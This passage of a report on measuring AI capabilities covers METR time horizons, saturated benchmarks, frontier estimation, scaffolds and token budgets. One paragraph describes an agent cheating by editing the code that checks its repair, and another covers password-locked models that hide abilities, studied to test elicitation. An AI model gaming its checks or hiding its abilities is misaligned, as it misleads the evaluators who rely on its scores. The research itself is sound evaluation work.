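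A few impossible questions can therefore lower one capability estimate and raise another. On the benchmark with faulty answer keys, they cap the estimate at 2.74. Among METR's short tasks, they would flatten the curve and so raise the strongest models' 50 percent horizons. But they would lower horizons measured at very high reliability. A METR researcher who helped devise the method pointed out that if faulty tasks capped every score at 98 percent, METR would estimate every model's 99 percent horizon at zero.

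Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR then tried about ten other reasonable ways to fit the results, such as giving all models the same slope or allowing a small chance of failure on even the easiest task. For recent models, these alternatives lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent.

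The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, but changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the 40 percent drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them.

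### Are the human times right?

Every time horizon also depends on measurements or guesses of how long the tasks take humans, and these are rough. METR estimates that 80 percent of the times from individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses fall within a factor of 4.

Random errors of this kind do not cancel out at the top of the range, because the largest values in a noisy set of measurements are more often overestimates than underestimates. Suppose many tasks truly take 10 hours, but METR's figures vary from 4 to 25 hours. The tasks labelled 25 hours will look the longest, although they are no harder than the others. A model that solves half of them will seem to have a horizon of 25 hours when it should be 10.

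METR tried two corrections. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. For the second correction, METR added further random errors to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and used that relationship to estimate the horizons without any errors. With METR's standard curve, this suggested a reduction of 25 to 40 percent for Opus 4.6. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction.

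Leaving out failed attempts, as METR does when it calculates human times, has the opposite effect. If a third person gave up on the 6-hour task after 20 hours, the human time would stay at 6, although the task takes some experts more than 20. Even counting that attempt as a success at 20 hours would raise the geometric mean to $\sqrt[3]{4\times 9\times 20}$, or about 9 hours. The METR researcher explained that METR excluded failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, though he accepted that including them would lengthen the task times.

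*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimated the size of this effect. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14 percent, but the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. An error shared by all the testers could have a much larger effect. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical experts by about as much as individual testers differ from each other, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3.

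ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers. If it did, the human times for the hardest tasks are too short, and the best models' horizons are too low. But METR thinks its times are generally too long, because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work in an ordinary job.

Applied one at a time, most of these corrections would put Opus 4.6 between 7 and 18 hours. That is well inside the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so none of them shows that the 12-hour estimate is wrong. They also don't support a general rule that saturated tests underestimate models, because most changes to the curve lower the estimate, while counting failures raises it. The lack of longer tasks leaves the estimate with hardly any upper limit.

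### Does ten times longer mean equally harder?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks. Their main model gives each task a difficulty of its own, which it infers from the results of all the models:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\theta,\qquad \theta=f(\log_2 T)+\text{random variation}$$

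Here $\alpha$ is the model's ability, $\theta$ is the task's difficulty, $T$ is the time the task takes a human, and $f$ converts that time into difficulty. METR in effect makes $f$ a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend as long as it never falls. With the random variation, two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and similar tasks can all be harder or easier than is typical for their length.

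They found that $f$ is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Suppose a tenfold increase in time adds 0.2 units of difficulty within the flat range and 1 unit beyond it. A model that improves by 0.2 units could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. The next 0.2 units would take it only to about 48 minutes.

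This fit predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, all old by 2026, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. The fit does less to settle the horizons of the newest models, but it shows how much those horizons depend on the shape of $f$. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that $f$ stays straight for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it were flat from 30 to 300 hours, a slightly better model could seem to have a horizon ten times as long, whereas if it were steep, a much better model might gain only a few hours.

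Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, $\alpha$, instead of horizons. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability at software tasks well, even where they are a poor measure of the length of task a model can manage. Like a value on Epoch AI's index, this ability has no natural unit.

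### METR's longer tasks

In November 2026 METR published results from a harder set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

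*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. That is more than twice the length at which METR had called its measurements unreliable in May. Using its old tasks, METR could have concluded little more than that such a model's horizon was at least 16 hours.

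Adding longer tasks raises the test's limit, but it is harder to check how long those tasks take humans, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. If guesses about long tasks are as rough as METR's earlier ones, a task labelled 40 hours might easily take 10 or 160. Averaging over many tasks would reduce the random part of these errors, but would not remove a shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

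METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can therefore outgrow a set of software tasks while remaining weak at other work that AI research requires.

Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR's time-horizon tasks can also be checked this way, so they may favour the skills that companies have trained most. The METR researcher made this point about the earlier tasks, and added that the same method gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. He estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes.

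The result on designing evaluations also has a measurement problem, the reverse of saturation. If every model's designs are useless, a model that is close to producing a useful one scores about the same as a model that is nowhere near. The S-shaped curve is as flat near 0 percent as it is near 100 percent, so the test may show no progress for some time and then a great deal at once.

### Estimating capability from correct answers

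Writing harder tests is slow and expensive, so an alternative is to get more information out of old ones. Two models may both answer a question correctly, but one may go straight to the solution while the other makes several mistakes and corrects them. Both answers get the same score, although the transcripts, the full records of what each model wrote and did, differ.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tests whether such differences can predict how models will do on harder questions. The researchers used existing benchmarks and pretended that the harder questions did not exist yet:

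1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. The models from one half-year, whose capabilities they treated as known, served as references for the next.
2. They called a question saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly, and set the remaining questions aside.
3. They gave a language model pairs of transcripts from the saturated questions, including only correct answers, and had it judge which transcript showed more capability.
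4. They used the reference models to turn these judgements into a capability estimate for each new model.
5. They compared the estimate with the capability that an item response model gave for the questions they had set aside.

They did this for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used no transcripts, so a typical error fell from about 1.2 units of capability to 0.5. But the baseline was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better.

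Comparing transcripts in pairs was important. The average squared error was 1.01 when the judge scored transcripts one at a time, and 0.86 for a method based on simple features such as length. Neither method predicted the new models' capabilities significantly better than the baseline.

The pairwise method worked best in coding and cybersecurity. It kept working for models well beyond the best reference model, which are the ones a saturated test has to measure. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge made the error three to four times as large in every field except mathematics, where the increase was smaller and might have been due to chance. This is a practical drawback because the companies with the most capable models usually keep their reasoning private. Even so, in a coding test with the reasoning hidden, the method beat the baseline for all six private models compared, including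 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results for earlier years were less consistent. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year comparisons. The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first models in the data that companies had trained to reason at length before answering. These models were much better at mathematics than earlier ones, but judges with only older models for reference rated their capabilities 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The average squared error for these five models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three models of the older kind from the same months. The unfamiliar look of the long reasoning explains only part of the error, because removing the reasoning from the transcripts still left an error of 3.37.

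## How can the best attainable performance be estimated instead of the average?

Five laboratories each train a model with the same amount of computing, and the models score 48, 57, 62, 65 and 68 percent on a benchmark, an average of 60. A sixth laboratory that wants to know what is possible with that much computing should look at the highest score, 68. Ordinary regression predicts 60, because it fits a curve through the average score at each level of computing.

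The winning score of 68 is not a safe estimate of the ceiling either. It is too low if all five laboratories missed a better training method, and too high if the winning model was lucky or had seen some of the questions. An estimate of the ceiling has to allow for both possibilities.

### Stochastic frontier analysis

Economists who study firms have the same problem. In theory, a production function gives the most a firm can produce from its inputs, yet for decades economists fitted average ones. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, describe the early attempts to do better. Some economists drew a curve that no firm lay above, but then one misrecorded firm could move the whole curve. Others let a fixed share of firms lie above it, a share that Aigner and colleagues called "essentially arbitrary". Their own model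 is

$$y=f(x)+v-u,\qquad u\ge 0$$

Here $y$ is output, usually in logarithms, $x$ stands for the inputs, and $f(x)$ is the frontier. The noise, $v$, can be positive or negative and covers weather, luck and measurement error. The shortfall, $u$, can only lower output, like the plucks in Friedman's model, and covers wasted effort and bad management.

Analysts usually assume that the noise $v$ is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. They usually assume that the shortfall $u$ is half-normal, meaning that it is distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, so small shortfalls are the most common. The average shortfall is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_u$, so average output lies about $0.8\,\sigma_u$ below the frontier.

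Fitting a curve to average performance instead of the best attainable puts the curve at the wrong level. According to a review by Kumbhakar, Parmeter and Zelenyuk (2018), *Stochastic Frontier Analysis*, ordinary regression still estimates the slopes correctly in large samples if shortfalls from the frontier are unrelated to the inputs. That condition may well fail for AI. If the laboratories with the most computing also come closest to the frontier, the average curve rises more steeply than the frontier does.

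An analyst can estimate $\sigma_u$ from the shape of the scatter around the regression curve. Noise spreads results evenly on both sides, while shortfalls stretch the lower tail. Under the half-normal assumption, the average cubed deviation from the curve is $-0.218\,\sigma_u^3$. If that average is −14 on a benchmark scored in percentage points, $\sigma_u$ is about 4, and the frontier is 3.2 points above the curve.

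The calculation is fragile because it depends so much on the tails of the distribution. A few suspiciously high scores stretch the upper tail and hide the shortfalls. If the upper tail is longer than the lower one, the standard method gives an estimated shortfall of zero.

The model can also estimate the shortfall of a single producer, though with much less certainty. With $\sigma_u=4$ and $\sigma_v=2$, a score 6 points below the frontier implies an expected shortfall of 4.8 points, with the rest due to bad luck. A score exactly on the frontier still implies an expected shortfall of 1.4 points, because good luck may have offset a shortfall.

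A loss that every laboratory shares cannot be detected from the scatter, because it does not change the scatter's shape. If every laboratory fails to use the same technique, worth 5 points, the estimated frontier is 5 points too low. Likewise, a uniform elicitation gap cannot be detected in Epoch AI's index. "Frontier" here means the best current practice, with an allowance for luck.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a production frontier to the cost of using AI models. It divides the cost of one attempt at a problem by the chance that the attempt succeeds. A model that costs 2 cents an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore costs 8 cents per correct answer. The frontier is the lowest such cost among all available models and a human expert. For hard mathematical problems, it roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.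 Erol and colleagues also found that two common ways of raising a model's accuracy, taking a majority vote over several answers and having the model revise its own work, seldom justified their cost. A ceiling that relies on these methods may therefore be attainable but not worth the money, which is another reason to state the budget.

### A percentile instead of an average

A simpler approach is to draw a curve that most models lie below, without separating luck from shortfall. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the 98th percentile to estimate what score a developer can reach with a given amount of computing for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model by post-training, such as training it on examples of following instructions, and many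 post-trained models can share one pre-trained base.

The data cover about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores for models that anyone can download, and about 2,400 more that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves. All took the same six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the fitted curve is

$$q(z)=y_0+L\,\sigma(a+\beta z)$$

where $z$ is the logarithm of pre-training computing and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from Epoch AI's index. The curve starts near $y_0$, never falls, and levels off at $y_0+L$.

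Ordinary regression penalises a miss equally in either direction. In quantile regression at the 98th percentile, a model 1 point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total penalty, while a model 1 point below adds 0.02. If 10 percent of models were above the curve, raising the curve slightly would reduce their penalty by far more than it increased the penalty for the models below. The reduction and the increase balance when 2 percent of models lie above the curve, since $0.98\times 2=0.02\times 98$.

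For a budget of $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the curves give 83 percent on IFEval (instruction following), 54 percent on MATH Lvl 5 (hard competition problems), and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (mainly knowledge).

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked it against the period that followed. On MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA, and the reasoning tests BBH and MuSR, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. Too many later models beat the curve on MATH Lvl 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, gave a similar result. The old curves still lay above the best of them almost everywhere except in mathematics, where the boundary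 had risen mainly for models that used the most computing power.

This is good evidence that some boundaries move slowly, but the test is easier than it sounds. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The share also doesn't measure how far models exceed the curve, so a model that beats it by 1 point counts the same as one that beats it by 30. Most of the leaderboard periods were three months long, which gave developers little time to find better methods.

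The boundary can move a long way over time. In a separate fit that uses model size and date, the 98th-percentile score on MATH Lvl 5 for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Some of the rise probably came from training models of the same size on more data, which takes more computing. Even so, the early mathematics boundary was about 90 points too low as a limit for models of that size.

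Zhang and colleagues say that the true boundary "could lie above our estimate" if some better kind of model or training is rare in the data. They would find this out only when more than 2 percent of the next period's models beat the curve.

The percentile also depends on who submits models. If hobbyists add 1,000 weak models to a leaderboard of 1,000, the 98th percentile drops to what used to be the 96th, although no model has become worse.

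### Which percentile is the frontier?

The stochastic frontier model can be used to check the choice of the 98th percentile. Kumbhakar and colleagues point out that choosing a percentile implicitly assumes how large the noise is relative to the shortfalls. When $\sigma_u$ is twice $\sigma_v$, the true frontier is near the 85th percentile. The table extends this calculation to other ratios, with a noise standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

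| $\sigma_u/\sigma_v$ | Percentile at which the frontier lies | Average minus frontier, in points | 98th percentile minus frontier, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 0 | +4.1 |
| 1 | 75th | −1.6 | +3.0 |
| 2 | 85th | −3.2 | +2.5 |
| 5 | 94th | −8.0 | +1.5 |
| 16 | 98th | −25.5 | 0 |

The 98th percentile is too high in every row except the last, so using it can replace an underestimate with an overestimate. But it is a much better estimate than the average in the rows with large shortfalls, which are probably the realistic ones for thousands of models of very uneven quality. If the shortfalls were even larger, the 98th percentile would also be too low.

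Zhang and colleagues chose a percentile rather than the maximum partly because the maximum tends to rise as more models are included, even if the added models are no better. They also wanted to describe what a competent developer can expect, which is less than the best anyone could do. Their boundary is therefore a deliberately cautious estimate of the frontier.

### Estimating what nobody has tried

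Both methods cover only existing models and setups. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to estimate how much untried prompt wordings, one narrow kind of setup, would add to performance.

They treat a prompt as a list of small pieces of advice. For a model that has to judge whether a text is concise, one piece might be "no filler words". They collect pieces from the web, from a language model's suggestions and from an existing program that improves prompts, keep those that reliably raise the score, and search for the best combination. Then they estimate how many useful pieces are still missing, using a formula that ecologists use to count species:

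$$\hat N=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

Here $S$ is the number of different pieces found, $f_1$ the number found only once, and $f_2$ the number found exactly twice. If a search finds 40 pieces, 12 of them once and 5 twice, the estimate is $40+132/12=51$, so about 11 are still missing. If the search keeps finding the same 40, few can be left. A curve fitted to the gains so far then gives a value for the missing pieces.

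When made partway through a search, these forecasts of later improvement were off by about 5 percent. On six benchmarks, the method also matched existing prompt-improving programs or beat them by up to 14 percent. Its estimate of the ceiling will still tend to be low because the species formula gives the smallest total consistent with the sample. The method also leaves out tools, fine-tuning, and anything about a prompt that can't be split into separate pieces, such as its tone. Economists can treat inflation as a sign that output has passed their estimate of potential, but evaluators have no similar sign that a better prompt exists.

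### Choosing the best answer after the fact

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate the best performance a group of models could achieve together. They ran 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. They then calculated the group's score under two kinds of perfect selection. The first uses the model most likely to get each question right. The second counts a question as correct if any answer from any model is correct.

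| Benchmark | Best single model | Best model for each question | Any correct answer in ten runs of every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 35.8% | 49.1% | 77.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | 40.8% | 49.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4% | 88.8% | 95.2% |

Fowler and colleagues report that perfect model choice cuts errors by 54 percent, and that ten runs with a perfect judge cut them by 82 percent. These figures average the percentage cuts on each benchmark, so they give great weight to nearly saturated tests. On one programming test, a rise from 97.4 to 99.5 percent counts as an 80 percent cut. Calculated from the average scores in the table, the cuts are 36 and 73 percent. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance", overstates the gain, which is about 13 percentage points of accuracy.

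Getting the larger gain by running all the models ten times cost an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times as much as running the best single model once. Fowler and colleagues expect that a smarter procedure, such as stopping at the first correct answer, would cost far less, but they did not test one.

All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells software for sending each question to the most suitable model. Martian benefits if people believe that using a single model leaves a lot of performance unused, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

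A bigger problem is that the perfect chooser picks answers using the answer key, so lucky guesses raise its score. GPQA Diamond has four options per question. If 21 models guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is $0.75^{21}$, or 0.2 percent. The perfect chooser would therefore score about 99.8 percent on graduate-level science questions even if the models knew none of the science.

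The version that chooses one model per question is less extreme, but it has a similar flaw. Fowler and colleagues correct it for luck between runs, because the model with the best record over ten runs was probably a bit lucky. If 21 models each had an even chance of solving a problem, the best record would average about 79 percent instead of 50. They estimate this effect by extrapolating to an unlimited number of runs, and check the result with a statistical model of question difficulty and each model's strengths. The correction lowers the average score from 89.4 to 88.8 percent, but it cannot remove luck that repeats in every run. If 21 models each guessed an answer at random and repeated it in every run, their results would not vary between runs, and the corrected figure would still be 99.8 percent.

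A perfect judge is less far-fetched for programming, because a user can often run the code and see whether it works. Nine failed attempts then do little harm if the tenth succeeds. Only performance that someone can get without knowing the answers counts as capability. To measure it, an evaluator would have to build a real system for choosing answers, account for its mistakes and cost, and test it on new questions. The gains Fowler and colleagues report are therefore upper limits on what choosing among these answers can add, and very loose ones for multiple-choice tests.

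### Errors that push estimates up

Much the same luck inflates the result when an evaluator tries several setups on one model and reports the best score. If ten setups are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a model with a true score of 60 percent will appear to reach about 63. The excess grows slowly with more setups, to 1.9 standard deviations for 21 and 2.5 for 100. It shrinks if one setup is much better than the others, because luck then has less influence on which one scores highest.

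A developer who tests ten versions of a model and publishes one result creates the same error, except that readers do not know there were ten. Developers can also report selectively by leaving out benchmarks on which the model did badly. Ho and colleagues compared reported and unreported benchmarks and found no clear sign of this. Their comparison could not detect selection among versions of a model, because the discarded versions never appear in any data.

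Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or their answers in training. A model that can solve 10 percent of a hard benchmark and has memorised the answers to another 10 percent scores 20 percent, twice what it should. Zhang and colleagues give a possible example, a small model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH Lvl 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36 and 8 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Contamination may explain the gap, because other developers usually reproduce a real improvement soon, and nobody else had come close to these scores.

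The evidence of contamination is weaker among leading models. Zhang and colleagues compared scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held in February 2025, with scores on MATH-500, an older test that every model in the comparison could have seen. If models released after the contest had learned its answers, they should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, they did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. This comparison can miss contamination that raises both scores. It could also suggest contamination where there is none, because newer models may have improved more at hard contests than at easier problems.

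An agent can cheat without having seen the test before. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might instead change the code that checks the repair. If it solves 60 percent of tasks honestly and cheats successfully on a quarter of the rest, it scores 70 percent. The risk probably rises with better elicitation, since an agent with more tools and time has more ways to interfere with the scoring. An evaluator who keeps the setup with the highest score may be choosing the one that makes cheating easiest.

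These errors all affect estimates of the upper edge more than they affect averages. In a group of 1,000 models, 5 contaminated ones with very high scores barely change the average or the 98th percentile, but they determine the maximum. If there are 30 of them, they also determine the 98th percentile.

The best protection is to repeat the winning setup on new, private questions. Suppose Heron's 71 percent came from the best of many setups on a public benchmark. If the same setup scores 66 percent on new questions of equal difficulty, about 5 points of the original score probably came from luck or memorised answers. The evaluator would need well over 200 questions to be sure, because chance alone often produces a 5-point difference between two tests of 200 questions. New questions do not stop an agent from cheating, so someone still has to read the transcripts, as METR's reviewers do.

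## How much capability do ordinary tests leave unmeasured?

Heron's score rose from 52 to 71 percent when the evaluator rewrote the instructions, let the model run its code and raised the computing budget. Because all three changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered. We also can't tell whether the whole 19-point gain reflects Heron's own capability, since running code exposes errors that Heron might never have found by itself. Researchers have tried to answer both questions for real models by changing one part of the setup at a time.

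The measured gains range from almost nothing to more than 30 points. Much of the variation comes from differences in how weak the starting setup was, so no single number describes the elicitation gap of current models.

### Prompts

A new prompt changes only the text a model reads, so it mostly reveals what the model could already do. If the prompt explains how to solve the problem, though, some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote it.

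It is hard to tell how much capability a prompt has missed, because nobody knows what else the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by training models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They knew the abilities were there, so they could check which methods recovered them without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, but they warn that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do.

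*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods in the same way. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective. These experiments rank the methods, but they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in ordinary models, because the researchers created the gaps themselves.

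### Agent software

A scaffold, which many researchers now call a harness, has more influence than a prompt. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as controlling what the model sees at each step, how its actions take effect and when the work ends. A model may fail because its scaffold dropped an important fact from the conversation or stopped the model one step too early.

In 2024 the choice of scaffold could nearly double a score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62 percent with heavy elicitation. This effect has probably shrunk for software tasks. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a range of 34 to 54 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across six scaffolds, but only 73 to 78 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 across three.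 The newer models had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the narrower range, because the best scaffold multiplied their odds of success by only 1.3 compared with the worst, and the older model's by 2.3. Some of the difference may also come from the number of scaffolds, since trying six tends to give a wider range than trying three.

Other benchmarks still show large differences. These come from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*:

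| Model | Benchmark | Weaker scaffold | Stronger scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | 69.7% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% | 46% |

The 34-point differences are between scores from a scaffold made for software repair and scores from a general-purpose one. They show how much an unsuitable scaffold can lower a score, but an evaluator who already uses the suitable one isn't missing those 34 points.

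Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, at least among leading models. Six of these models scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro with the same scaffold, while switching scaffolds changed Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. This is a good reason to be cautious about leaderboards, but it is weaker evidence about what determines capability, because models chosen for being comparable will have similar scores.

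Starace ran a more controlled comparison, with three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The scaffold mattered most for Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy on the harder tasks varied by 28 points, although Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only about 6 points.

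The 28-point figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two, so the tools may explain part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a scaffold that forces the model to plan look more useful than it would normally be.

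A company's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its models. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested five models on 570 cases, using the scaffold associated with each model's family and then Inspect, a general evaluation framework. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its own scaffold than with Inspect, GLM scored 6.8 points lower, and the other three showed no clear difference.

### METR's comparison

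Some people doubt METR's time horizons because METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one. Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools for their own models, so one might expect much longer horizons with those tools.

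In February 2026, METR reported that it had found no sign that Claude Code or Codex got better results from two models than the agent scaffolds it had used before, ReAct and Triframe. A researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with METR's earlier runs by resampling the tasks many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so it was if anything worse.

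One likely reason is that people normally use these tools interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway.

This is good evidence that commercial software would not make METR's horizons several times longer, but much weaker evidence against a moderate gain. Opus 4.5's 9.5-point gain on SWE-bench Pro multiplies its odds of success by about 1.5. With slopes like those that roughly reproduced METR's curves for Opus 4.6, the same increase in odds would lengthen a time horizon by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks gives a more precise comparison than METR's wide published interval for Opus 4.5 suggests, but it could still miss a 1.5-fold difference. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex,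 a version of GPT-5 that might suit Codex better, and it described its adaptations of both tools as rough.

### When the software supplies the ability

A scaffold can add ability as well as reveal it. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) to look for 9 security flaws they had planted in a program. The full pipeline found all 9, but it included handwritten search patterns, a handmade collection of attacks and a tool that detects memory errors. Without the handmade parts, the same model found no flaws that a crash could confirm, and pointed to the right line of code for only 2.

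Most of that ability came from the people who built the pipeline. A scaffold that only keeps the model's notes in order and passes on error messages contributes much less, since it contains no knowledge of the task. An evaluator who isn't sure how much a scaffold contributes can run a much weaker model in it. If the score barely drops, it comes mostly from the scaffold.

Whether the added ability should count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a criminal could do with a model needs the score of the whole system, while someone choosing between models needs to know what each contributes. If building a pipeline takes an expert three months, the stated budget for a capability ceiling should include those months.

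*Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses an item response model to estimate separate abilities for the AI model and the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its estimates for AI models correlated at 0.974 with estimates from runs that all used one scaffold. The close match may partly reflect how little the data constrain the method, since each AI model appeared with only about three scaffolds. Like Epoch AI's index, the method can't detect a loss that every setup shares.

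### More computing per task

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words and pieces of words) a model may read and write during a task. A model that reaches the limit fails, even if it was about to succeed. Raising the limit clearly reveals ability the model already had, because the model still does all the work.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They raised the token limit well above its usual level on five benchmarks. The last column, calculated from their results, shows the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

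| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
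| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in the token limit, Terminal-Bench scores rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores. Extra tokens appear to add little on Terminal-Bench because its limit was raised by only about a third. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath average is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

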